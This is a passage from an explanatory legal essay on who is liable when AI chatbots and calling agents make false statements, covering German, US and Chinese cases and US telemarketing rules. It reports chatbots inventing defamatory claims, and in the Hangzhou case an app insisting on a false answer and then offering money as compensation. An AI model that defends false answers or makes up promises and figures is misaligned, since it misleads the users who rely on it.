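A Hamburg court has also ruled against a chatbot's operator, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*. Grok, the chatbot xAI runs on the social network X, had falsely claimed that a German association received government funding. According to the OECD entry, the operator is liable for publicly accessible false statements. The entry is a short AI-generated summary from the same database that misreported who was liable in the Aesthetify case, so its account of the court's reasoning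 may be unreliable. The result is consistent with the Munich court's approach.

### Why the rules for search engines did not apply

Both sides cited two judgments of the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 the court held that a search engine doesn't have to check web pages before listing them, because people can't make sense of the internet without search engines, and the operator has no contact with the pages' authors and can't find out whether their claims are true. The operator has to act only after receiving specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The 2013 autocomplete ruling, which Aesthetify had also cited, made Google responsible for its suggestions in principle, but normally only once it knew of the possible violation.

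The Munich court thought neither ruling fitted AI Overviews. People can find web pages without them, so a duty to check the overviews would not endanger search. Google can also check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages the software used. The autocomplete ruling didn't fit because autocomplete only suggests questions, while the overview had answered one.

The judges were willing to consider that the duty to check might arise only after a complaint. This made no difference because the publishers had complained by e-mail and through the form, and Google had still not made the comparison. But the court refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. The publishers could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never made the claims. If Google could also ignore any violation that took some effort to verify, the publishers would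 have had nobody to sue.

Comparing the overview with its sources would have caught the worst error, since the law firm's article was about another company. But this check would miss false claims copied accurately from a source. In Germany, the person who makes a damaging factual claim generally has to show it is true. Google submitted customer reviews complaining about the publishers, and the court held that reviews by unknown users did not show that the complaints were justified. A business whose AI agent accurately summarises bad reviews of a competitor could therefore still lose in court.

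The court classed some of the claims, including the one about dubious practices, as opinions. German law protects even harsh and unreasoned opinions, but the judges gave these opinions little protection because they rested on the false link with the other firms. An algorithm had also generated them, so they did not express anyone's conviction. By that reasoning, a chatbot's unfavourable opinion of a rival would get less protection than the same opinion from a sales clerk.

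### Links, warnings and hurried readers

Google also argued that sensible users knew not to trust AI blindly and could see from the links that the text drew on other people's pages. The court replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement with more research does not normally excuse its author. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. A front-page headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page.

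The overview, too, was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone accepted that they had to open all the links. The Hamm court had made a similar argument against Aesthetify.

According to the judges, nothing in the overview indicated that it might be unreliable, and users had to click a three-dot symbol to see more information about the sources. The judges did not decide what effect a clear warning in the text would have had. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the court found a disclaimer insufficient, but the judgment is narrower.

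### What the publishers won

The court issued a preliminary injunction, which is a provisional order made after a shortened procedure. It awarded no damages, which would require separate proceedings and proof that Google was at fault. The order covers eight claims about the first company and seven about the second, with the same maximum fine as in Aesthetify's case. Google objected that its overviews had already changed, but the court held that the claims could reappear because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again.

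Part of the request failed. The publishers wanted Google to stop claiming that they worked with a debt collection company. The court did not think this claim damaged their reputation, so they had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement did not mention it. They also objected to a claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but neither overview contained that claim. At most, readers might have drawn that conclusion themselves. The publishers have to pay a fifth of the court costs.

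Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. There appears to have been no decision on an appeal since then, and the policy tracker entry *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* (Digital Policy Alert) lists the injunction as in force. In Germany, appeals over preliminary injunctions end at the higher regional court. The Federal Court of Justice, which may review the Aesthetify judgment, can therefore rule on AI Overviews only if one of the parties starts full proceedings.

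### The radio host who lost in Georgia

American claimants have to prove more. Mark Walters, who hosts a radio show about gun rights, sued OpenAI over an answer that ChatGPT gave to a journalist named Riehl. A Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, dismissed the case in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes it as apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory content from a chatbot.

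Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit that did not involve Walters. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT make mistakes before. He established within an hour and a half that the summary was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

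OpenAI won on three grounds, each sufficient on its own. The first was that ChatGPT's answer had no defamatory meaning. The test in Georgia is whether a reader could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts, and Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that Judge Cason applied it to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Such a reader would have known about the warnings. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes Cason's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it can provide inaccurate information. Walters also failed to show that Riehl had believed the summary.

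The second ground was lack of fault. *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (Mealey's, 2025) notes that Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate. The judge held that he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

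Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, writes that Walters could not prove negligence either, because OpenAI led the industry in reducing hallucinations and took great care to warn users. Negligence is the standard for most private claimants, so this finding could help OpenAI in later cases. It will be less useful to a shop, which can't cite its own research on hallucinations. The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages.

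The disclaimers worked for OpenAI partly because the only known reader was an experienced user who knew about the lawsuit and soon discovered the mistake. Warnings alone should not be enough, since a newspaper could not avoid liability by printing on every page that some of its articles may be false. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), an article by two practising lawyers, also advises companies that disclaimers alone are insufficient.

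### A solar company that lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, has a stronger case than Walters, and its dispute with Google closely resembles the one in Munich. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Google's autocomplete suggested "lawsuit" after the company's name, although there was no lawsuit. An AI Overview for one of the suggested searches then stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River, among other firms, over hidden fees. According to the company's complaint, none of the pages Google cited contained this claim.

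Unlike Walters, Wolf River says it knows of readers who believed the statement and acted on it. It alleges that in March 2025 a customer asked about the supposed lawsuit, did not accept the chief executive's assurance that Google was wrong, and cancelled a $150,000 contract. The company told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google will presumably argue that customers left for other reasons.

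The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of financial loss. If Wolf River is not a public figure, it probably has to prove only that Google was negligent. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge ruled on 9 January 2026 that it had missed the 30-day deadline and sent the case back to Minnesota's state court. The ruling did not address defamation, and no later ruling seems to have been reported.

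### What Google knew about Robby Starbuck

Public figures can still win if they show that the company knew about the false statements and did nothing. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is trying to prove this against Google in Delaware. He lists 22 statements from August to October 2025 in which Google's AI tools falsely linked him to, among other things, sexual assault, a criminal record and the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He had complained in public posts in 2023 and 2024 about other false statements. He wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, shortly before the first of the 22 statements, and its legal department received both letters.

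On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams (2026), refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so she did not find that Google had defamed anyone.

Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams replied that the Georgia judge decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence, including unrebutted expert testimony about the warnings. In Starbuck's case, nobody had yet established which users saw which disclaimers. She added that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, which removes one of the arguments that helped OpenAI.

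Starbuck will eventually have to show that the people at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice. Showing that the company as a whole had the relevant information isn't enough, much as the English court in *Armstrong v Strain* would not combine two people's knowledge into one fraud. Google objected that the letters had gone to lawyers and not to the engineers who could have corrected the software. Adams thought the legal department might have been among those responsible, or might have passed the letters on to them. Her ruling gives companies a reason to act on such letters, since an ignored complaint may be the best evidence of malice a claimant can get.

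Some of Starbuck's other evidence is weak. His allegation that 2,843,917 users received false statements about him comes from Google's AI, as does an "admission" that its makers had deliberately biased it against people like him. Adams would not rule out that the software had access to such information. But a language model normally has no record of its conversations with other users, and will readily produce a precise figure when pressed. Google's records should show how many people saw the statements.

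Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta, whose chatbot had also linked him to the Capitol riot. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck then advised Meta on AI bias. Settlements like this are one reason there are few American rulings. According to Bloomberg Government, most such suits have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often before a court addressed the main issues.

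### Whether Section 230 protects generated text

American online companies have a defence that German ones lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prohibits treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a Facebook user defames someone, the victim can sue the user but not Meta.

The Section 230 defence fails if the company is itself a content provider. Tushnet (2026) explains in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that the statute applies this term to anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A chatbot's operator seems to fit this description well. Reason, a libertarian magazine that values Section 230, treats the chatbot as the speaker but says the law's application to generative AI is hotly debated.

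The best argument for protection is that a language model only recombines what other people have written. This is plausible for a summary that follows its sources closely, but very weak for the statements about the German publishers and Wolf River, because no one else had provided the false information. The second reason in the LG München I decision would therefore carry over quite easily to American law.

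The closest American rulings concern advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of investment scams sued Meta over fraudulent advertisements on its platforms. In March 2026, a federal court in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the company's generative AI had allegedly helped to write the advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the court nevertheless dismissed the case in June because federal securities law displaced the claims. In *Suddeth*, also decided that March, Meta's defence succeeded because the claimants had focused on how its algorithms spread content.

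Other decisions also depend on what the AI did. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites a 2024 ruling that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate users' posts. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 early in a case when a claimant alleges that AI contributed materially to unlawful content. A lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025) instead expects courts to extend the protection as far as they can. Congress has not resolved the matter. Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would have denied AI companies immunity for what their systems generate.

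The two American defamation rulings do not help determine whether Section 230 applies. The court in *Walters* ruled on three grounds, none of which was Section 230, and Google did not raise Section 230 when it asked Judge Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case.

An ordinary business that rents a language model might try a different version of the defence, arguing that the model's developer is the "other" content provider and that the business merely displayed the text. This argument seems untested. The business would have to explain why it was not even partly responsible for an answer that its own instructions and documents had shaped.

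### A chatbot that accuses a rival

Suppose again that the sofa shop's chatbot tells a customer that the rival across the road sells stolen furniture. In Germany the rival could probably get an injunction quickly, without having to show carelessness or lost sales. German unfair competition law also prohibits businesses from spreading damaging factual claims about a competitor unless they can prove them true. The shop would have to prove the accusation even if the chatbot had taken it from an anonymous online review.

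An American rival would first need to find someone else who had read the answer. A shop's chat is private, unlike Google's AI Overviews, which appear to anyone who types the same search. If the rival's owner asked the chatbot herself, its answer to her would not normally count as publication to a third party. If a customer came forward, the rival could demand the shop's chat logs to find out how many others had received the same answer.

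The furniture shop would then have to prove negligence, since a local business is unlikely to be a public figure. It would probably also need evidence of lost business. Starbuck's claim survived under Tennessee law because he alleged emotional distress, which a company cannot suffer. In England, a trading company must show serious financial loss, which one message to one customer would rarely cause.

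The shop could not expect its disclaimer to work as well as OpenAI's did. OpenAI's user was a journalist checking a familiar document, while the shop's customers may assume that a furniture dealer has heard things about other dealers.

A shop can avoid most of this risk by not letting its chatbot discuss competitors or named individuals, which the chatbot rarely needs to do to make a sale. Google can't do the same with a search engine. Businesses whose AI agents have to describe other people, such as those that compare products or screen tenants, could have the software check each claim about a named person or company against its source and leave out any the source doesn't support. They would also need to judge whether the source is reliable.

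A business needs a way to get complaints to someone who can change the software. The Munich court counted the publishers' first e-mail to Google as notice, even though it went to an address that did not process complaints. Bloomberg Government expects American courts to treat a failure to act after notice as evidence of reckless disregard. In a small business, the same person often reads the e-mails and manages the chatbot, so an owner who ignored such a complaint could hardly argue, as Google did, that the complaint went to the wrong department.

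## A Chinese court and the chatbot that promised compensation

Mark Walters lost to OpenAI partly because the only known reader of ChatGPT's false summary had realized it was wrong. A Chinese user surnamed Liang had a similar difficulty when he sued the company behind a general-purpose chatbot, because he had caught its mistake himself. He also relied on the chatbot's promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) if its answer was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes, held that the promise did not bind the company and dismissed his claim. Neither side appealed.

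This was China's first ruling on liability for a hallucination. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a summary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates it to December 2025 and cites a notice the court published on the 29th, though many reports date the ruling to January 2026. The full judgment was not yet public when the lawyers wrote in February. The most detailed account of the facts and reasoning is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) in 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper from Zhejiang province.

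The company had built both the app and its language model, so it was both the deployer and the model developer. Liang accepted the app's user agreement in March 2025. On 29 June he asked the app about applying to a college. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that he was asking on behalf of a sibling. The answer described a campus that the college did not have. When he objected, the app repeated that the campus existed and generated the promise of compensation. It acknowledged the error only after he pasted in admissions information from the college's website, and it then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

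He did so on 25 July, but claimed only 9,999 yuan. Chinese courts charge a flat fee of 50 yuan for claims of up to 10,000 yuan, which may explain the figure.

### Why the promise did not bind the company

In Chinese law, as in German law, contracts are formed through *declarations of intent*, which are statements showing that someone means to create a legal effect. Offers and acceptances are both declarations of intent. Only human beings, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations can make them, so the court held that the chatbot could not have promised anything in its own right. That is hardly controversial, and Liang needed the promise to be the company's anyway, because a promise by the chatbot itself would have been worth nothing to him.

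The court added that software without legal personality cannot be a company's agent, representative or messenger. But a business can still make offers through something that isn't a person, such as a ticket machine, so the court also asked whether the company had used the model as a tool to set or convey its own intentions. It found that the company had not, because no one there had decided to offer compensation and the app's function was to look up information and write text on any subject.

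The court also did not think Liang could reasonably have relied on the promise, because neither common understanding nor business practice gave him grounds to trust a randomly generated commitment. Some people do trust such promises. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes a security guard who attracted wide attention in China after an AI offered him 100,000 yuan for his poetry and proposed a date for the signing, which never took place. But Liang had a weaker case than the guard might have had. The promise to Liang came up in an argument about a mistake he had already noticed, and companies don't normally pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a college. He also does not seem to have acted on the promise, apart from suing.

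There was also no evidence that the company had told the public it would be bound by whatever the app generated. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, notes in his comment on the case that the user agreement's terms counted against Liang too. An English or American court would very probably also have refused to enforce the promise, because the company had done nothing to give the app apparent authority to make it.

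### Why liability depended on fault

Liang also argued that the false information had harmed him. He had to show carelessness unless the app was a product. Chinese manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defective products even if they were not at fault, but under the general rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, people are liable for harm only if they were at fault.

The court classed the app as a service, as China's interim regulation on generative AI does. It reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use and that there is no workable standard for inspecting its quality. The court said the chatbot's text is not usually highly dangerous and that the provider can't sufficiently foresee or control what it will contain. It also feared that liability without fault would overburden providers and hold back the industry.

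The German judges in Hamm thought that a clinic had enough control over a chatbot that a supplier had set up for it, yet the Hangzhou court found that a company with its own language model had too little. Much of the difference lies in the range of questions each chatbot could face. Aesthetify could expect questions about its two famous directors, but a general-purpose app can be asked about any campus of any college in China, or anything else. CTILS reports that the Hangzhou court considered it technically unfeasible for the company to check the accuracy of all its output. The claimants also sought different remedies, as the German association wanted an order to stop and Liang wanted money.

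And classifying the app as a product would probably not have saved his claim. Under Chinese law, a product is generally defective only if it poses an unreasonable danger to people or property. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes a court applying that test to a car's emergency braking system. A false statement about a campus doesn't endanger anyone, so the classification would matter far more to someone who became seriously ill after following a chatbot's medical advice.

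### What care the company owed

In the court's view, a provider's duty of care depends on the kind of content. The provider has a strict duty to screen out material that the law prohibits. Cheng calls this an obligation of result, meaning that the provider is at fault as soon as such material appears. For accuracy, the provider only has to make a reasonable effort by warning users and taking technical precautions.

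The warning has to be conspicuous and explain that answers may be wrong. The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface, and the court found this sufficient. According to a later report on the case in 浙江法治报 (2026), the company told users on screen that the content was for reference only and asked them to check it carefully.

It also required a direct and timely warning in certain high-stakes situations. Many families would consider a college application high-stakes, but CTILS describes the category more narrowly, as professional questions involving personal or property safety. Under that description, a general notice was enough. Still, such a notice is less effective when the app insists that it is right and offers money if it is wrong.

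A provider must take technical precautions standard in the industry and make its service at least as reliable as the market average. The company showed that its app retrieved documents before answering, as the sofa shop's chatbot did, and that it had several layers of safeguards. Its model had also completed the security assessments and filings that the state requires. The court would expect more of a service for health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

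Under this test, whether a company used the usual methods matters more than whether they worked. In Liang's case they did not, although the correct information was on the college's own website. An industry average is also a low standard if the whole industry makes many mistakes. 浙江法治报 cites a February 2025 report by a Tsinghua University team, in which several popular models hallucinated in more than 19% of factual tests. American negligence law does not let an industry set its own standard in this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for sending them out without working radios, even though tugboat owners did not generally supply radios.

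But the average rises as models improve, so a provider that took enough care in 2025 could be at fault for running the same software two years later. Judge Xiao, who heads a division of the Hangzhou court, considers this flexibility an advantage of requiring fault.

Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless. He alleged pure economic loss, saying he had missed the chance to apply and had spent money on checking the answer and on the dispute, but he offered no evidence of it. The court also found that the false information had not materially affected his decision about the application. Jake Moffatt, by contrast, had relied on a chatbot's answer when he bought two airline tickets.

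### If a shop's own chatbot had made the promise

Suppose the sofa shop is in China, and its chatbot tells the buyer that the shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days. Little of the court's reasoning about the 100,000 yuan would help the shop. Its chatbot isn't a legal person either, but the shop installed it to explain the terms of sale, so the shop does use it to convey its intentions. A 30-day refund is an ordinary promise, and customers usually rely on what customer service tells them. Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law (2018) also binds parties to contracts they conclude through automated systems they use. The shop could still argue that the chatbot's answer never became part of the contract.

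The China Consumers Association, a national body that handles complaints, makes much the same distinction. *AI客服承诺不实怎么办* (齐, 2026), a People's Daily article, reports the association's view that a business's own AI customer service cannot be liable itself, but its output is part of the service the business provides. Answers from somebody else's general-purpose AI generally don't count as official commitments by the seller. The association cannot decide cases, and it did not say that sellers must honour every answer. It did list "AI answers do not represent the company's position" among the reasons businesses give for refusing to perform.

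One complaint to the association was very different from Liang's case. In April 2026, a man surnamed Gong was choosing a car on a used-car company's app. The company's official AI agent, Xiaogua, told him that the price of 28,700 yuan included the transfer and registration fees. He paid a 2,000 yuan deposit, and a salesperson then asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. By his account, he relied on the answer before he paid, he can put a figure on the extra cost, and the answer came from the company handling the sale.

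北京日报's *人工智能客服的“官方承诺”算数吗* (2026) reports that later in August the association told consumers not to rely on AI-generated content alone for prices, contract terms or after-sales service, and to confirm these through the seller's official channels or the contract itself. A seller could argue that a buyer who ignored this advice was careless. But the seller's own chatbot looks like an official channel, and the association had earlier named "official customer service" as a place to check the output of other AI systems.

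If the buyer sued in tort instead, she would have to prove fault, and the shop could point to its warnings and its retrieval software. It would have more trouble with the argument about control, since it has one returns policy and knows customers will ask about it. In September 2026, China's highest court issued guidance telling judges to distinguish general-purpose models from specialised ones, and to weigh the setting in which a business uses AI when they assess fault (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026).

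DLA Piper thinks the German and Canadian rulings suggest that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. The Hangzhou ruling is consistent with that view, because the defendant did not run the college or sell places at it. Liang did not rely on the chatbot's statements or suffer a loss, so a negligence claim would have failed almost anywhere. The dispute over products and services is more specific to Chinese law, but it did not affect whether the promise was binding.

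### Innovation and the cost of mistakes

In a comment published with the newspaper's account, Judge Xiao argues that strict liability at this early stage could have a "chilling effect" on the technology. A conventional product has a fixed form and known risks, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer to each open-ended request. The highest court has since issued guidance that makes fault the default for harm involving AI unless a statute provides otherwise. Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court gave a similar reason, and explains that the guidance creates no new law but carries considerable practical authority.

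Requiring fault means the user bears the loss when the provider took reasonable care and the answer was still wrong. Xiao accepts this and urges people to treat chatbots as aids and verify what they are told. Checking was easy for Liang, who only had to look at the college's website. It is much harder for people who ask a chatbot because they don't know where else to look or couldn't judge the answer. A provider could spread the cost of such errors over all its users, but it can't know how much any of them will risk on a single reply, and under strict liability it might refuse to answer many useful questions. Requiring fault seems a defensible compromise for general-purpose apps, provided courts demand more than average care as the technology improves.

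Chinese judges have not given AI providers a general exemption from liability. 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), which describes how the guidance came about, mentions the Hangzhou ruling and another case in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented crimes. It also reports that the highest court's adjudication committee thinks companies cannot take the profits without the responsibility. Under the guidance, a provider is liable if its system generates text that damages someone's reputation and the provider fails to act promptly after a complaint. The complaint must include initial evidence and the complainant's identity.

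The argument from innovation has little to do with a shop's refund promise, because a contract claim does not depend on fault. A shop that finds this too risky can have its chatbot answer refund questions with the exact text of the policy.

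## AI agents that call, text and email people who did not ask

Liang and Jake Moffatt each asked a chatbot a question, but businesses also have AI agents call, text and email people who never asked them anything, usually to sell something. A stranger who answers such a call has no contract with the business, and a court would be reluctant to find that the business had assumed responsibility to someone it had never dealt with. She also has less reason than Moffatt to believe what she hears. If a false statement leads her to buy something, she can bring the same claims as the sofa buyer. But most people hang up or delete the message and lose only a little time.

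An AI agent can repeat the same error thousands of times. Suppose the sofa shop has an agent phone 10,000 people about its clearance sale, and the agent wrongly tells 200 of them that they can return a sofa within 30 days. Few of those people will buy a sofa, and fewer will try to return it. They would also struggle to bring a class action, because a language model words every call differently, so each person would have to show what she heard and whether she relied on it.

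American law deals with unsolicited calls, texts and emails mainly by regulating the contact itself. Someone who receives an unlawful sales call can often claim a fixed sum even if they believed none of it.

### Consent to an artificial voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) prohibits the use of "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in most calls to homes and mobile phones, unless the recipient has agreed to it. The recipient can recover $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly.

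In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (8 February 2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial. A sales call with such a voice therefore needs the recipient's prior express written consent (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies*, 2024). The call needs this consent even if a live employee is on the line controlling the voice.

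Robocalls that use AI-generated voices remain legal under the same restrictions as older recorded calls, as *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out. The FCC (2024) overstated its ruling when it announced in a press release that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal.

The restrictions have little to do with whether the agent's statements are true. If the sofa shop had no consent for its 10,000 calls, it would owe at least $5 million even if its AI agent had always described the returns policy correctly. If everyone had consented, the 200 misinformed people could recover nothing under the TCPA. Businesses therefore have a strong reason to collect consents and very little reason to check what their agents tell people. According to National Law Review (2024), the FCC proposed further requirements for AI-generated calls and texts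 in August 2024, including telling people that AI had generated the call. That disclosure would make recipients more careful but would not make the call more accurate.

Text messages get less protection because they have no voice. The TCPA also restricts automatic dialling systems, but in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Software that texts a list of customers normally doesn't use one. Recipients of unwanted texts mostly have to rely on the national do-not-call registry. If a text counts as a call, someone on the registry who receives more than one unlawful sales text from the same business within 12 months can claim up to $500 for each.

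### When another company does the calling

Many businesses hire other firms to find customers. In 2007 Philip Charvat sued the satellite television company EchoStar, whose television business later became Dish Network, over 30 sales calls, 27 of them prerecorded. EchoStar answered that independent retailers had made the calls. The trial court accepted this because the retailers decided how to market the subscriptions and whom to call. The appeals court asked the FCC what the statute meant, as did a court in Illinois that was hearing a suit by the federal government and four states against Dish over similar calls.

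In *The Joint Petition Filed by DISH Network, LLC* (2013), the FCC ruled that a seller does not generally "initiate" a call that an outside telemarketer places, but can be vicariously liable for it under ordinary agency law. Ropes & Gray's *FCC Rules Sellers May Be Vicariously Liable for Third Party Telemarketers Violations* (2013) explains that a seller may be liable if the telemarketer is its agent in the full sense, if the telemarketer has apparent authority, or if the seller ratifies the calls afterwards. Squire Patton Boggs (2013) gives the example of a seller that knows a telemarketer keeps breaking the rules and fails to terminate it.

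The FCC expressly rejected Charvat's position that sellers should be liable for any call made for their benefit, on that basis alone, according to Arent Fox's *FCC Issues Declaratory Ruling on Actions of Third-Party Telemarketers*. For example, Dish is not liable when a fraudster sells genuine Dish subscriptions without its knowledge.

The ruling also listed facts that may indicate apparent authority. *FCC Clarifies that a Seller May Be Held Vicariously Liable* summarises them: the telemarketer can see the seller's prices or customer information, enter data into the seller's systems and use the seller's trade name, or the seller has written or reviewed the telemarketer's scripts. Most of these facts will often apply to an outside firm that makes calls with an AI agent. The agent can't sell much without the seller's name, prices and customer records, and if the seller writes the agent's instructions,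 that is close to writing its script.

Some of these facts fit the doctrine badly, however, because consumers can't see who has access to a customer database and so can't base a belief about authority on it. Such access is better evidence that the seller controlled the telemarketer, which would make the telemarketer an agent in the ordinary way. Dish challenged the list in court, and *DC Circuit Court Holds that FCC Guidance on Agency Law* reports that the judges treated it as non-binding guidance. National Law Review (2022) still expected courts to find it persuasive because there was almost no other discussion of the question.

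A business can owe very large damages for calls its agent makes. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network*, a North Carolina jury found in 2017 that one of Dish's retailers had acted as Dish's agent. The jury awarded $400 for each of 51,119 calls to people on the do-not-call registry, and the judge tripled this to about $61 million because Dish had wilfully ignored what the retailer was doing. According to Faegre Drinker (2013), the FCC advised sellers to choose reputable telemarketers, monitor them with reasonable diligence and require them by contract to cover any losses.

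If the caller is software, the agency relationship is still between the business and its calling supplier. A shop that runs the AI agent itself initiates the calls, so it has no outside telemarketer to blame. If the shop instead rents a calling service, uploads a list of numbers, writes the instructions and starts the calls, it would probably still count as the initiator. The calls come from the supplier's servers, but the shop made nearly all the decisions. The supplier would face a greater risk of liability if it chose whom to call and what to offer. In 2015 the FCC stated that a company can be so involved in placing a call that the law treats it as having initiated the call.

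### How much the FCC's rulings still count

Until 2025, most federal trial judges had to accept the FCC's reading of the TCPA. Seven federal appeal courts had taken the view that only an appeal court could question the FCC's orders (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025). The Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, a case about faxed advertisements. Trial judges must now interpret the statute themselves, while giving the agency's interpretation "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case.

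The core of the 2013 ruling should survive this. It applies ordinary agency law, and in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) the Supreme Court wrote that it had no cause to question the FCC's position on vicarious liability. The ruling on AI voices also looks fairly safe, since a computer-synthesised voice is artificial in the everyday sense. The statute mentions prerecorded voices separately, so "artificial" presumably covers something else. This weakens the argument a business could make that Congress was thinking of recordings that ignore the listener's replies, not software that can hold a conversation.

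The requirement of *written* consent is more open to legal challenge, because the statute requires only "prior express consent" and the FCC added the requirement that it be in writing. A judge who follows the text closely might accept a spoken "yes" that an AI agent obtained on an earlier call.

Judges disagree about whether people on the do-not-call registry can sue over text messages. In July 2025 an Illinois federal judge held in *Jones v. Blackstone Medical Services* that they cannot, because a text is not a "telephone call". On the same day an Oregon judge held the opposite in *Wilson v. Skopos Financial*. A business that sends AI-written texts across the country therefore faces different rules in different courts.

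### Lies in a sales call

Another agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), does have a rule against false statements. Its Telemarketing Sales Rule prohibits sellers and telemarketers from misrepresenting, among other things, the total cost of what they sell, their refund policy, and any endorsement by another person or organisation. The sofa shop's 200 calls about returns would therefore violate it. Since 2024 the ban on misrepresentation has also covered sales calls to businesses. The FTC told the FCC, which was gathering evidence about AI calls, that it was using all its existing tools against the new risks.

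The FTC can seek refunds or an order to stop without proving that the shop intended to mislead anyone. To obtain civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation, it must show that the business knew, or should have known under the circumstances, that its conduct was deceptive and prohibited. A shop whose AI agent unexpectedly invents a refund policy could probably avoid penalties for the first day's calls, but this would be much harder by the second month. AI calling services usually produce transcripts, and a business that could have searched 10,000 of them for the word "return" will have trouble explaining why it did not know about the false policy.

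Anyone who gives a seller or telemarketer "substantial assistance" also breaks the rule if they know, or consciously avoid knowing, that the other party is violating it. This can apply to a supplier that has no contract with the people being called. In January 2024 XCast Labs, a company that carried calls over the internet, settled FTC charges that it kept carrying illegal robocalls after repeated warnings. The settlement included a $10 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because XCast could not pay. The knowledge requirement is demanding, though. An AI supplier may know that language models sometimes invent facts, but that doesn't mean it knows a particular furniture shop is misdescribing its returns policy. If the supplier had left a stack of complaints about that shop unread, that would be much better evidence that it consciously avoided knowing.

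Recipients can rarely sue under the rule themselves, because the underlying statute requires actual losses of more than $50,000. That leaves almost all cases to the FTC and state attorneys general. A person who agreed to a call and heard something false therefore normally recovers nothing under federal telemarketing law, even though a person who received a truthful call without agreeing to it can recover $500.

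### The fake Biden call

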